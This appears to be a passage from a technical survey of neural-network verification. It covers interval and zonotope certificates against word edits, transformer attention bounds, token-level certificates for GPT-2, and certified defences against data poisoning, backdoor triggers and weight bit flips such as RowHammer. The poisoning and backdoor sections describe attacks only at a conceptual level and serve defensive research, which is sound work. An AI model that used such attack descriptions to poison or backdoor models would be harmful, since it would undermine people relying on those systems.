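describes the straight line between the two words, and the sum 1.3 + 0.1e has the range [1.2, 1.4]. The points between the words are still meaningless. With five substitutes the zonotope has to enclose six points, which usually takes several symbols and adds more empty space.

The choice of synonyms also matters. In ordinary embeddings, "good" and "bad" often lie close together because they occur in similar sentences. Researchers therefore look for substitutes in counter-fitted embeddings, which pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. A fixed list of synonyms still ignores context. For example, replacing "fine" with "penalty" works in a sentence about parking, but not in one about fine acting.

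*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* applies such boxes to small models that classify film reviews, allowing up to eight substitutes per word. On ordinarily trained models, intervals certified no reviews, while attacks gave only an upper bound of about 50% on the true robust accuracy. After IBP training, intervals certified between 38.5% and 59% of the reviews, depending on the model. This training lowered standard accuracy to between 62% and 68%, though a gentler training schedule later did much better.

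### Insertions and deletions

Boxes at fixed positions work poorly when the attacker can delete a word, because every later word shifts to an earlier position. Deleting one word from "the film was good" can put "the" or "film" in the first position and "film" or "was" in the second. Independent boxes for these positions would also cover "film film good" and many other sequences that no single deletion produces.

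ARC, which Yuhao Zhang, Aws Albarghouthi and Loris D'Antoni published in 2021, avoids this for recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes one word at a time and summarises the words so far in a hidden state. The user specifies which edits the attacker can make and how many of each, such as "duplicate up to two words and replace up to two words with synonyms". Edited sentences that begin with the same words share the hidden states for those words, so ARC computes those states only once.

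A toy network shows the method. It starts with the hidden state h = 0 and computes h ← 0.5h + x for each word, and the sentence consists of three words with the values 2, 1 and 3. The attacker may delete one word. For each position, the verifier keeps one interval for every number of deletions used so far:

| Original words processed | No deletion | One deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | [1, 2] |
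| 3 | 4 | [2, 4] |

The entry [1, 2] combines two cases. If the attacker deleted the first word, the network has read only the 1 and its state is 1. If the attacker deleted the second, it has read only the 2 and its state is 2. The verifier processes the third word once for both cases, which gives [3.5, 4], and adds the state 2 for the case where the attacker deletes the third word. The three possible results are 3.5, 4 and 2, and the final interval is the tightest one that contains them.

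Other edits add terms to the merge. A substitution feeds in the box around the synonyms, and a duplication applies the same word twice. A 100-word sentence with seven possible edits per word can be changed in about 9.5 billion ways using up to four edits, but the table has only 505 entries. If different edits have separate budgets, the table must be larger, with one column for each combination of counts.

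Merging loses precision when the states differ a lot, and recurrent networks can amplify the loss. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* tested two common types, LSTMs and GRUs, by changing a single token and measuring the largest change, or radius, that intervals could certify. Within 16 more tokens, the median radius had fallen to about one eight-thousandth of its starting value. At 128 tokens, intervals certified nothing. This happened even though the networks were damping the change.

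ARC therefore includes a training method. It builds on A3T, an earlier method by the same three researchers. A3T searches for the most harmful choice among some of the edits, as adversarial training does, and covers the rest with intervals. Zhang and his co-authors found that networks trained with ARC resisted combinations of edits better than those trained with earlier methods.

Zhang (2024), in *Towards Robust Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Software*, applied ARC to LSTMs, bidirectional LSTMs, and networks that follow the grammatical tree of a sentence. He also corrected the original program, which had included some sentences with three duplications when the budget was two. This had made its bounds looser than necessary, but still sound. In preliminary work, he extended ARC to transformers that read from left to right by treating a one-layer transformer as two recurrent networks that interact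 in parallel.

### Inside a transformer layer

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have no single hidden state. Each layer computes three vectors for every token with affine functions: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update token i, the layer compares its query with the key of every token j it may look at, turns the scores into weights and averages the values:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

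wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (sum over all m of exp(sᵢₘ))

outputᵢ = sum over all j of wᵢⱼvⱼ

Here d is the number of entries in the query vector. The second line is the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. This whole step is called attention. An ordinary two-layer network follows it, along with layer normalisation, which rescales each vector.

In the networks of earlier sections, every multiplication had a fixed weight on one side. In attention, both the query and the key depend on the uncertain input. Suppose each is a single number:

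q = 1 + 0.5e, k = 1 − 0.5e

Both factors lie in [0.5, 1.5], so interval arithmetic puts the product in [0.25, 2.25]. The true product is 1 − 0.25e², which lies in [0.75, 1]. A zonotope allows only linear terms, so it has to replace e² with a new noise symbol that has no connection to e.

DeepT, which Gregory Bonaert and colleagues published in 2021, does this for whole vectors. Its fast version bounds all the quadratic terms together using vector norms, while a slower version examines the products of noise symbols one by one. In the example, treating e·e as any value in [−1, 1] gives the range [0.75, 1.25]. Recognizing that a square is never negative gives the exact range, [0.75, 1]. With q noise symbols there are about q² products, so the extra precision takes much more computation.

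DeepT's abstract domain, the multi-norm zonotope, adds a second set of noise symbols to the usual one:

x = c + Aφ + Be, with ‖φ‖₂ ≤ 1 and every eⱼ in [−1, 1]

The symbols φ represent an attacker's changes to an embedding, which are limited in Euclidean distance. If a neuron equals 3φ₁ + 4φ₂, its range is [−5, 5], because the Euclidean norm of (φ₁, φ₂) is at most 1. A classical zonotope would bound each symbol separately between −1 and 1, which gives [−7, 7]. The symbols e represent the approximation errors that accumulate from layer to layer.

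Softmax combines exponentials, a sum and a division, and the numerator also appears in the denominator. Suppose two scores both equal e, so that they rise and fall together. Each weight is then always 0.5. Intervals put each exponential in [0.37, 2.72] and their sum in [0.74, 5.44], so dividing gives a weight between 0.07 and 3.7, although no weight can exceed 1. DeepT divides the numerator and denominator by the numerator first:

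w₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁))

The shared symbol cancels in s₂ − s₁, so the difference is exactly 0 and the weight is 0.5. DeepT also uses the constraint that the weights add up to 1 to tighten the result.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's components and divides by their standard deviation. For a vector with two components and x₁ > x₂, the first output is

((x₁ − x₂)/2) / ((x₁ − x₂)/2) = 1

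whatever the values are. If the difference x₁ − x₂ ranges over [0.1, 1], intervals divide [0.05, 0.5] by itself and return [0.1, 10]. When the difference can come close to 0, the upper bound becomes enormous. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues, who built an earlier transformer verifier in 2020, avoided the problem by training networks that subtract the mean but don't divide, and DeepT's main experiments did the same. Those certificates therefore cover a simplified transformer.

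On classifiers of this kind, DeepT certified average radii up to 28 times as large as those certified by the best earlier method. It was also the first verifier to certify transformers against synonym substitution in long sentences. Checking each variant of those sentences separately would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

Later work mostly refines the same steps. For a product xy with both factors in [−1, 1], two planes are sound lower bounds:

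xy ≥ x + y − 1

xy ≥ −x − y − 1

Any weighted average of the two is also sound, so a verifier can tune the weights for each property, as α-CROWN tunes the slopes at a ReLU. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, propose two families of tunable bounds for the products in attention. With these bounds, they verified many problems that existing methods, including one whose fixed planes minimise an average gap, could not. The advantage of the tunable bounds grew with the depth of the network.

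In *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) use hybrid constrained zonotopes for softmax. These extend the constrained zonotopes described earlier with symbols that can take only two values, so they can represent sets that aren't convex. Finding the range of a neuron then normally requires an integer programming solver, which is too slow for large models, so Winninger and colleagues work on the dual problem instead.

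### How large a transformer verifiers can handle

Ladner and colleagues list transformers among the networks that α,β-CROWN's bound-propagation library supports. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition, which treat patches of an image as tokens, have two or three layers and roughly 70,000 parameters each. Even at this size, α,β-CROWN could not prove all the properties. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, more than 1,700 times as many as each of these vision transformers. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes transformer verification as still "at a very early stage".

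GPU memory is one obstacle to certifying language models, as it is for large image classifiers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, divide the matrices of weights and bound coefficients among several GPUs, using methods developed for training large models. This allows larger networks to be verified, but it doesn't tighten the bounds.

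Another approach uses a large language model to turn a whole sentence into one vector, and a small classifier to label that vector, for instance by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier analyses only the classifier. The competition's safeNLP benchmark, which supplied the sentence classifiers in CORA's experiment, works this way.

The difficulty then lies in choosing the input region. In *NLP verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between geometric regions and the meanings they should represent. A small ball around a sentence's vector may contain no other sentence, in which case a proof about the ball covers no rewordings. A large ball may contain sentences with a different meaning, for which the same answer would be wrong. Casadio and colleagues propose ways to measure the gap, and fit the regions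 more closely to sentences with similar meanings in both training and verification. The proof still doesn't cover the language model that produces the vectors, so the certificate doesn't apply to a new rewording if the model maps it to a point outside the region.

### Proofs about generated text

A generative language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, then adds one token to the text and repeats. The simplest robustness property is that the most likely next token stays the same when the embeddings change slightly.

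*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests this property on the full 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which has 12 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Computing precise bounds for every token would take too much computation, so the method uses a zonotope for the 20 highest-scoring tokens and a simpler bound for the rest. A token's score is the dot product of its vector and the model's final hidden vector. If the hidden vector moves by at most D, the score changes by at most D times the length of the token's vector. A low-scoring token therefore can't affect the result if this limit keeps its score from rising far enough.

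At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 text samples. The result depends on a safety multiplier of 2.0 that enlarges the bounds. With a multiplier of 1.5, an attack changed the top token for two certified samples, so those certificates were false. This weakens the 40% figure, because 2.0 may also be too small, even though no failure is known at that value. The radius is also far smaller than the typical distance between the embeddings of two words. Someone who can only type text can't make a change that small, so the certificate doesn't cover replacing even one word with a synonym.

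Two other projects from September 2026 also use zonotopes on generative models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies CORA to language models with published weights. This takes about 1.4 minutes per transformer block for each text sample, so a model with 32 blocks would need about 45 minutes per sample. ZonoGPT, by Duong, Le and Nguyen, works towards an abstract domain for large GPT models.

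A certificate for one token doesn't cover a whole answer. If the model always picks the most likely token, the answer is guaranteed to stay the same only if the proof succeeds at every step. If it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, even an unchanged prompt can produce different answers.

*BEAVER* (2025) addresses that randomness. For one fixed prompt, it bounds the probability that the model's response satisfies a given constraint. It builds a tree of partial responses, and each run of the model extends one of them by every possible next token. Suppose the complete responses found so far include some that satisfy the constraint, with a total probability of 0.63, and some that violate it, with a total of 0.20. The remaining 0.17 belongs to unfinished responses, so the true probability lies between

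0.63 and 0.63 + 0.17 = 0.80

If the next step splits an unfinished branch of probability 0.10 into 0.08 that satisfies the constraint and 0.02 that violates it, the bounds narrow to 0.71 and 0.78. The bounds hold at every stage, whereas an estimate from sampled responses can be wrong by chance. However, they apply to a single prompt, and changing one word of it requires a new tree.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) bounds the fraction of a set of inputs for which a property holds with at least a given probability. The example is a specialised GPT-2 model that turns the description of a part into an ordered list of operations, where a useful property might be that drilling always comes before threading. The method replaces the model with a simpler random process with fewer states, proves an interval that contains the fraction, and refines the states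 where the interval is too wide. It suits a narrow task with structured input much better than open conversation.

For large models, people often settle for statistical estimates of robustness. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) estimate how often random changes to an input alter the output, without needing the model's parameters. Like other tests, this doesn't prove robustness.

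### Free rewording and long conversations

To certify a language model against changes in wording, a verifier needs the set of token sequences that keep the original meaning, and nobody has a formula for that set. Synonym lists and small numbers of edits don't cover it. For example, "I enjoyed it" can replace "the film was good", though the two share no words and differ in length. A verifier could in principle start from all sequences of 20 tokens, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 there are about 10⁹⁰ of them, nearly all meaningless. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists an adequate mathematical model of tokens and changes in meaning among the open problems. According to the paper, abstract interpretation is so far applicable only to small networks, but proofs of individual properties should become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

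Text length is a separate problem because a transformer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so each new message adds more uncertain products to the analysis. Some recurrent models are easier to analyze because their state has a fixed size. Suppose the state follows h ← 0.5h + u, where u can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1 at each token. If h lies in [0, 2.2], the next state lies in [0.9, 2.2], which is inside that interval. This one calculation proves that a state starting at 0 stays in [0, 2.2] for any number of tokens.

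*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* extends this argument to Mamba and two related types of model. Each certificate covers a film review together with any number of copies of a fixed neutral passage, and allows the attacker to replace words with synonyms in the review and in every copy. One type of model, trained with these bounds in its loss, had a standard accuracy of 83.7% and was certified on 72.2% of the reviews.

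These models have only two layers, and part of their stability comes from forgetting. After about 4,000 words of neutral text following a review, the researchers could find no trace of the review in the model's state. This forgetting doesn't harm the certificate, but it makes the models useless for a long conversation. The passage also has to be known in advance. When the researchers allowed the context to be any text made from a given set of tokens, they certified 76% to 86% of the reviews with one token, which amounts to a single word repeated, and none with eight different tokens.

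## Attacks on training data and on stored weights

An attacker can also change the network itself by altering its training data, which is called data poisoning, or its stored weights. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which poisoning 1% of the training data made a network misclassify chosen inputs.

In attacks on training data, the perturbation set contains whole datasets. Each dataset produces a different network, and a certificate must show that all of these networks classify a given test input correctly. Training them one by one is rarely possible, because an attacker who may flip any ten of 128 labels already has about 2 × 10¹⁴ options.

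Verifiers treat the training run as one long program. They start from the known initial weights and, after every training step, compute a set that contains all the weights the attacker could have produced. At the end, they run the test input through the network with this whole set of weights. Certified training also computes bounds during training, but uses them to find weights that are easy to verify.

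### A training run with one weight

Suppose a model predicts wx for an input x and trains on a single example, with input 1 and label y. With the loss (w − y)² and a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent computes

w ← w − 0.2(w − y)

The correct label is 1, but the attacker may change it by 0.1 either way, so y lies in [0.9, 1.1]. Starting from w = 0, the first step gives w = 0.2y, which lies in [0.18, 0.22]. For the second step, interval analysis computes

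w − y ∈ [0.18 − 1.1, 0.22 − 0.9] = [−0.92, −0.68]

w − 0.2(w − y) ∈ [0.18 + 0.136, 0.22 + 0.184] = [0.316, 0.404]

The true range is smaller. Collecting the two terms in w gives 0.8w + 0.2y, which lies in [0.324, 0.396]. The original formula contains w twice, and interval analysis treats the two copies as independent, so its upper bound uses w = 0.22 outside the bracket and w = 0.18 inside it.

If d is the width of the range, one step changes it as follows:

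true range: d ← 0.8d + 0.04

intervals: d ← 1.2d + 0.04

| Steps | True width | Interval width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 7.47 |

Gradient descent brings different weights closer together, because a higher weight has a larger gradient and moves down further. Interval analysis combines the highest weight with the gradient of the lowest, so the gradient term widens the range instead of shrinking it. After 20 steps, the true range of w is [0.89, 1.09], but interval analysis gives [−2.75, 4.72]. If the model answers "A" whenever its prediction exceeds 0.5, the true range is narrow enough to prove that the attacker cannot change the answer for x = 1, while the computed interval is too wide to prove this.

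Rearranging the formula solves the problem for one weight. In a network, the gradient depends on the weights through every layer, so there is no simple way to remove all the repeated terms. Smaller steps don't help if training needs more of them. With half the step size and 40 steps, the interval width is 8.9, whereas a single step of size 0.5 would give w = y, with the exact width of 0.2.

### FullCert

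*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) runs an entire training procedure in interval arithmetic. For each training example, it bounds the network's outputs, then the gradient of the loss, then the new weights. Subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, so the interval for a weight never gets narrower. Lorenz and colleagues also argue that, for a simplified convex problem, the analysis starts to diverge once the weight intervals contain the optimum, because the gradient interval then no longer points in one direction.

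The attacker in their threat model may change every feature of every training example, and of the test input, by up to ε. One dataset was Two-Moons, which has two classes of points in the plane arranged as interlocking half circles. The other, MNIST 1/7, contains only the handwritten ones and sevens. Certified accuracy, starting from untrained networks, was

- 75% on Two-Moons with ε = 0.001
- 60% on MNIST 1/7 with ε = 0.0001

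Both tasks have two classes, so guessing would be right about half the time. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.0001 is only about a fortieth of the difference between neighbouring grey levels in an ordinary 8-bit image. Training first on 100 examples that the attacker could not modify raised the certified accuracy, because fewer training steps then had to be analysed.

Certified accuracy falls quickly as the changes get larger. For smaller networks on Two-Moons, it averaged 82% at ε = 0.001, 72% at 0.01 and 37% at 0.1. At ε = 0.01, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 1 increased certified accuracy from 71% to 75%, which Lorenz and colleagues attribute to fewer steps.

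### A limited number of poisoned examples

Many attackers can reach only part of the training data. Abstract gradient training, which Sosnin and colleagues introduced in 2024, assumes the attacker can tamper with at most n examples. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of this threat model. The attacker may change the features and labels of n examples by a bounded amount, remove n examples, or replace n with anything.

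Training usually averages the gradients of a batch of examples before each step, which limits what a few poisoned ones can do. Suppose four examples have the gradients 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for some weight, with an average of 0.5, and the attacker may replace one of them. An arbitrary example could have an enormous gradient, so the training procedure has to clip every gradient to a fixed range, here [−1, 1]. The worst replacements give

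highest average: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 1) / 4 = 0.7

lowest average: (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.6 − 1) / 4 = 0.075

If a batch of 400 contained 100 copies of each example, one replacement could move the average only to between 0.496 and 0.502, so large batches give much tighter bounds. The certificate applies only to training that clips its gradients, although clipping is unnecessary if there are no replacements.

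The method loses precision in two places besides the interval arithmetic. It picks the worst n examples separately for each weight, although a real attacker has to choose the same examples for all weights. It also lets the attacker choose n new examples in every batch. The certificates assume that the attacker cannot influence the initial weights, the order of the examples or settings such as the learning rate.

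Training usually takes less than twice as long when the bounds are computed, so Sosnin and colleagues could apply the method to problems larger than Two-Moons. For a network with 50 hidden neurons that predicts household electricity use, the bounds on the average error remained informative even when the attacker could slightly change all 10,000 examples in a batch. Deeper and wider networks had weaker guarantees.

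Sosnin and colleagues tested a network that classifies retinal scans as normal or abnormal. They first trained it without one rare kind of abnormality, then trained only its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed that abnormality. The certified accuracy stayed above the accuracy before this second stage until about 600 labels per batch could be wrong, or 20% of the scans showing the rare abnormality. When the attacker could instead change pixels by slightly more than 0.02 in about 500 scans, the second stage was no longer guaranteed to improve accuracy. The attacker couldn't affect the first stage, so these figures don't describe a network trained entirely on suspect data.

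The version for removed data is also useful without an attacker. If a prediction provably stays the same after any n people withdraw their data, an operator could keep answering that query until the network is retrained.

### Encoding the whole training run exactly

A mixed-integer program can keep the relationships that intervals lose. It contains a copy of the weights for every training step, a binary variable for each ReLU on each example, and a binary variable for each training example that equals 1 if the attacker changes that example. The solver then finds the lowest and highest final value of each weight.

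Lorenz and his co-authors had applied this approach to one training step at a time. Sosnin and colleagues encoded all 14 steps of a training run together, for a model with ten weights trained on 128 examples, one of which could have a flipped label. The table shows the total width of the final intervals for the ten weights and the time taken to compute them.

| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
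| Intervals | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Linear program | 207.7 | 3 minutes |
| Exact products, no integer variables | 201.9 | 9 hours |
| Integer variables, approximate products | 16.6 | 2.5 hours |
| Integer variables and exact products | 15.3 | 54 minutes |
| The same, one step at a time | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| The same, five steps at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |

Most of the improvement comes from the integer variables, and only if the solver handles the whole run at once. Solving it in pieces of five steps gave wider bounds and took much longer.

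Sosnin and colleagues confirmed the result by training the model with each possible label flip. Every bound in the fifth row was exact, because some flip produced that value. For a single flip, training 128 small models is much easier than solving the mixed-integer program. The program becomes useful when there are too many combinations to try, but the experiment doesn't show how well it works in that case. The program's size is also a serious obstacle, because the number of variables grows with the number of weights times the number of training steps.

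### Splitting the data and voting

Deep partition aggregation, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed in 2020, provides a different kind of certificate, which does not require analysing the training procedure. The method divides the training data into separate parts by a fixed rule, trains one model on each part and returns the models' most common answer.

Suppose that, of 3,000 models, 1,800 answer "7" and 900 answer "1". Flipping one training label affects only the model that trained on that example. As in the patch defence, one changed vote reduces the lead of 900 by at most two, so the attacker cannot change the result with fewer than 450 flips. This holds however sensitive each model is to its data, so the bound doesn't weaken as the number of training steps grows.

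Sosnin and colleagues compared abstract gradient training with partitioning on label flips in MNIST. Cross-entropy with ten classes makes their intervals very loose, so they first compressed each image to 32 numbers. Partitioning still gave stronger guarantees in every case they tested. Abstract gradient training did better than an earlier method based on randomized smoothing, but only for small numbers of flips.

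Partitioning requires a different and much larger classifier. The published MNIST result used 3,000 models, which took about 20 hours to train, whereas abstract gradient training computed its certificates in seconds. With 60,000 training images split among 3,000 models, each model gets about 20 labelled examples. That may be enough for handwritten digits, but harder tasks need more data per model, and using fewer models reduces the number of poisoned examples the vote can withstand.

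Voting also gives no protection if the attacker changes every example slightly, as FullCert's threat model allows, because every model may then change its vote. Interval methods are better suited to this attacker, although they can certify only tiny changes.

### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that the network behaves normally unless a pattern called the trigger appears in its input. Sosnin and colleagues mention a lane-detection system that misreads lane markings when a traffic cone is in view. The attacker changes both the training data and the test input, so the verifier has to account for both together.

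Separate certificates for each kind of attack do not guarantee robustness against an attacker who combines them. In the one-weight example, suppose the model answers "A" when its prediction exceeds 0.75, and the attacker can also change the test input from 1 to any value between 0.8 and 1.2.

| What the attacker changes | Lowest prediction |
|---|---|
| Only the label | 0.89 |
| Only the test input | 0.79 |
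| Both | 0.89 × 0.8 = 0.71 |

Poisoned training data and a changed test input can together alter the network's answer even when neither could alone. FullCert handles this by running an interval for the test input through a network whose weights are also intervals, and all of its results above cover such combined attacks. On the retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues found that a trigger that changes each pixel by 0.009 reduced certified accuracy below 50% even without poisoned training data, so the network was already hard to certify against small changes to its inputs.

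BagFlip, published in 2022, extends the voting approach to backdoors. It trains 1,000 models on random samples of the data and protects against an attacker who flips a few features or labels. Its guarantee holds with high probability, while FullCert's is certain. When Lorenz and colleagues compared them, each method worked against the changes it was designed for and failed against the other's. Backdoor certificates have been limited. An earlier smoothing method, which used 100 black-and-white digits, could guarantee the answer if the attacker changed two pixels in total across all the training images and the test image.

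### Changed weights

A network's weights can change in memory after training. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) describes RowHammer, an attack that repeatedly accesses some rows of a memory chip until bits in neighbouring rows flip. Weights can also change without an attacker. VeriVITAL's *Weight Perturbation Verification (ModelStar)*, part of the documentation for the NNV verifier, lists rounding, hardware faults and variations between the analogue components that some AI chips use to store weights as causes. It also warns that bit flips can change the answers for chosen inputs while leaving overall accuracy intact, so an accuracy test may not reveal them.

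Zubair, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ModelStar*, certify networks whose weights can vary within intervals. ModelStar represents the possible values at each layer by star sets, which consist of a centre, multiples of shared symbols and linear constraints on those symbols, much like constrained zonotopes. If only one layer has uncertain weights and the input is a single known image, the set of values before that layer's ReLUs is exact. For example, a neuron with input 3 and weight 2 + 0.1e computes

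3(2 + 0.1e) = 6 + 0.3e

which is linear in the symbol e. Later ReLUs still require approximation.

Giving every weight its own symbol would take too much memory for large layers. In a fully connected layer, each weight affects only one neuron, so ModelStar can combine all the symbols for a neuron into one without losing information. A weight in a convolutional layer affects many neurons, so combining symbols there discards the relationships between those neurons.

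The tests changed every weight in a layer independently, by up to a given percentage of the difference between the layer's largest and smallest weights. The earlier method in the table is by Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues (2020).

| Perturbed layer | Weights in the layer | Largest change | Certified by ModelStar | Certified by the earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer of an MNIST network | 802,816 | 0.03% | 189 of 200 images | 52 of 200 |
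| First fully connected layer of VGG19 | 103 million | 0.01% | 15 of 20 images | 8 of 20 |

On VGG19, a large image classifier, ModelStar sometimes took about twice as long as the earlier method. It averaged two hours per image when the weights could change by 1%. On a convolutional MNIST network, it certified all 20 test images for weight changes of up to 0.5% in the first layer and 0.2% in the second, but only 0.05% in the third. Zubair and colleagues attribute most of this drop to combining symbols, which was necessary from the third layer on.

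These percentages are small compared with the errors that motivate the method. Storing weights as 8-bit numbers spreads 256 levels over their range, so rounding can change a weight by up to 0.2% of the range. That is more than six times the change certified for the first layer in the table. The certified change would allow rounding to 11 bits.

Bit flips can change a weight far more. If an 8-bit number represents a weight of 5, flipping its lowest bit gives 4, but flipping its highest bit gives −123, a change of half the number's range. ModelStar can give a single weight a wide interval and keep the others fixed. However, an attacker who can flip one bit could choose any weight, so covering the first layer of the MNIST network this way would take 802,816 analyses for each image, one per weight.

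### When weights and inputs are both uncertain

Zonotopes and linear bounds handle affine layers exactly only if the weights are fixed. Let the neuron above receive an input of 3 + 0.5e₂ instead of 3:

(2 + 0.1e₁)(3 + 0.5e₂) = 6 + 0.3e₁ + e₂ + 0.05e₁e₂

The last term multiplies two unknowns, so the layer is no longer affine in them. Replacing e₁e₂ with a new symbol, as verifiers do for products in attention, gives the range [4.65, 7.35], while the true range is [4.75, 7.35]. The error is small for one neuron, but m input symbols and q weight symbols can produce mq products. ModelStar encloses these products in a box, adding at most one new symbol per neuron.

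The same products appear if two layers have uncertain weights, because the first layer makes the input to the second uncertain. They also appear in poisoning certificates from the second training step onwards. ModelStar still did much better than the earlier method when Zubair and colleagues perturbed two layers of the MNIST network. For some sizes of perturbation to the third and fourth layers, ModelStar certified all 200 images and the earlier method certified none.

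Zubair and colleagues kept the input fixed in all their experiments and left a more precise joint analysis of weights and inputs to future work. According to *NNV3* (2026), which presents the current version of the NNV verifier, ModelStar can handle uncertain weights and inputs together, using over-approximations when several layers are uncertain. In 2021, Yu-Lin Tsai and colleagues published a bound on how far joint changes to weights and inputs can reduce the margin between two classes.

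In *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, Duong, Nguyen and colleagues combine two changes to the input image, blur and pixel noise, while the network's weights stay fixed. Their tool, VeriDou, nevertheless uses the same mathematics as ModelStar's exact case. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours, using a set of weights called the kernel. The kernel is uncertain but the original image is known, so the blurred image is linear in the kernel weights. VeriDou adds the pixel noise after the blur, so the noise is never multiplied by the kernel weights. It can therefore express both changes as an extra affine layer in front of the network and pass the result to an existing verifier such as α,β-CROWN.

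Duong and colleagues tested five image classifiers on 14,340 problems. Pixel noise alone produced counterexamples for 0% to 20% of the problems, depending on the network, while blur and noise together produced them for 65% to 99%. These percentages include only counterexamples that an automatic measure rated similar enough to the original image.

The perturbation set for motion blur at angles from 0° to 45° includes more than realistic blurs. Its kernel has 11 entries that vary independently between 0 and 0.2. The entries of a real blur kernel add up to 1, but these can add up to anything from 0 to 2.2, so the set also includes images much darker or brighter than the original. Enlarging a perturbation set can only add counterexamples, and some of those found here may depend on a change in brightness that no camera shake would cause.
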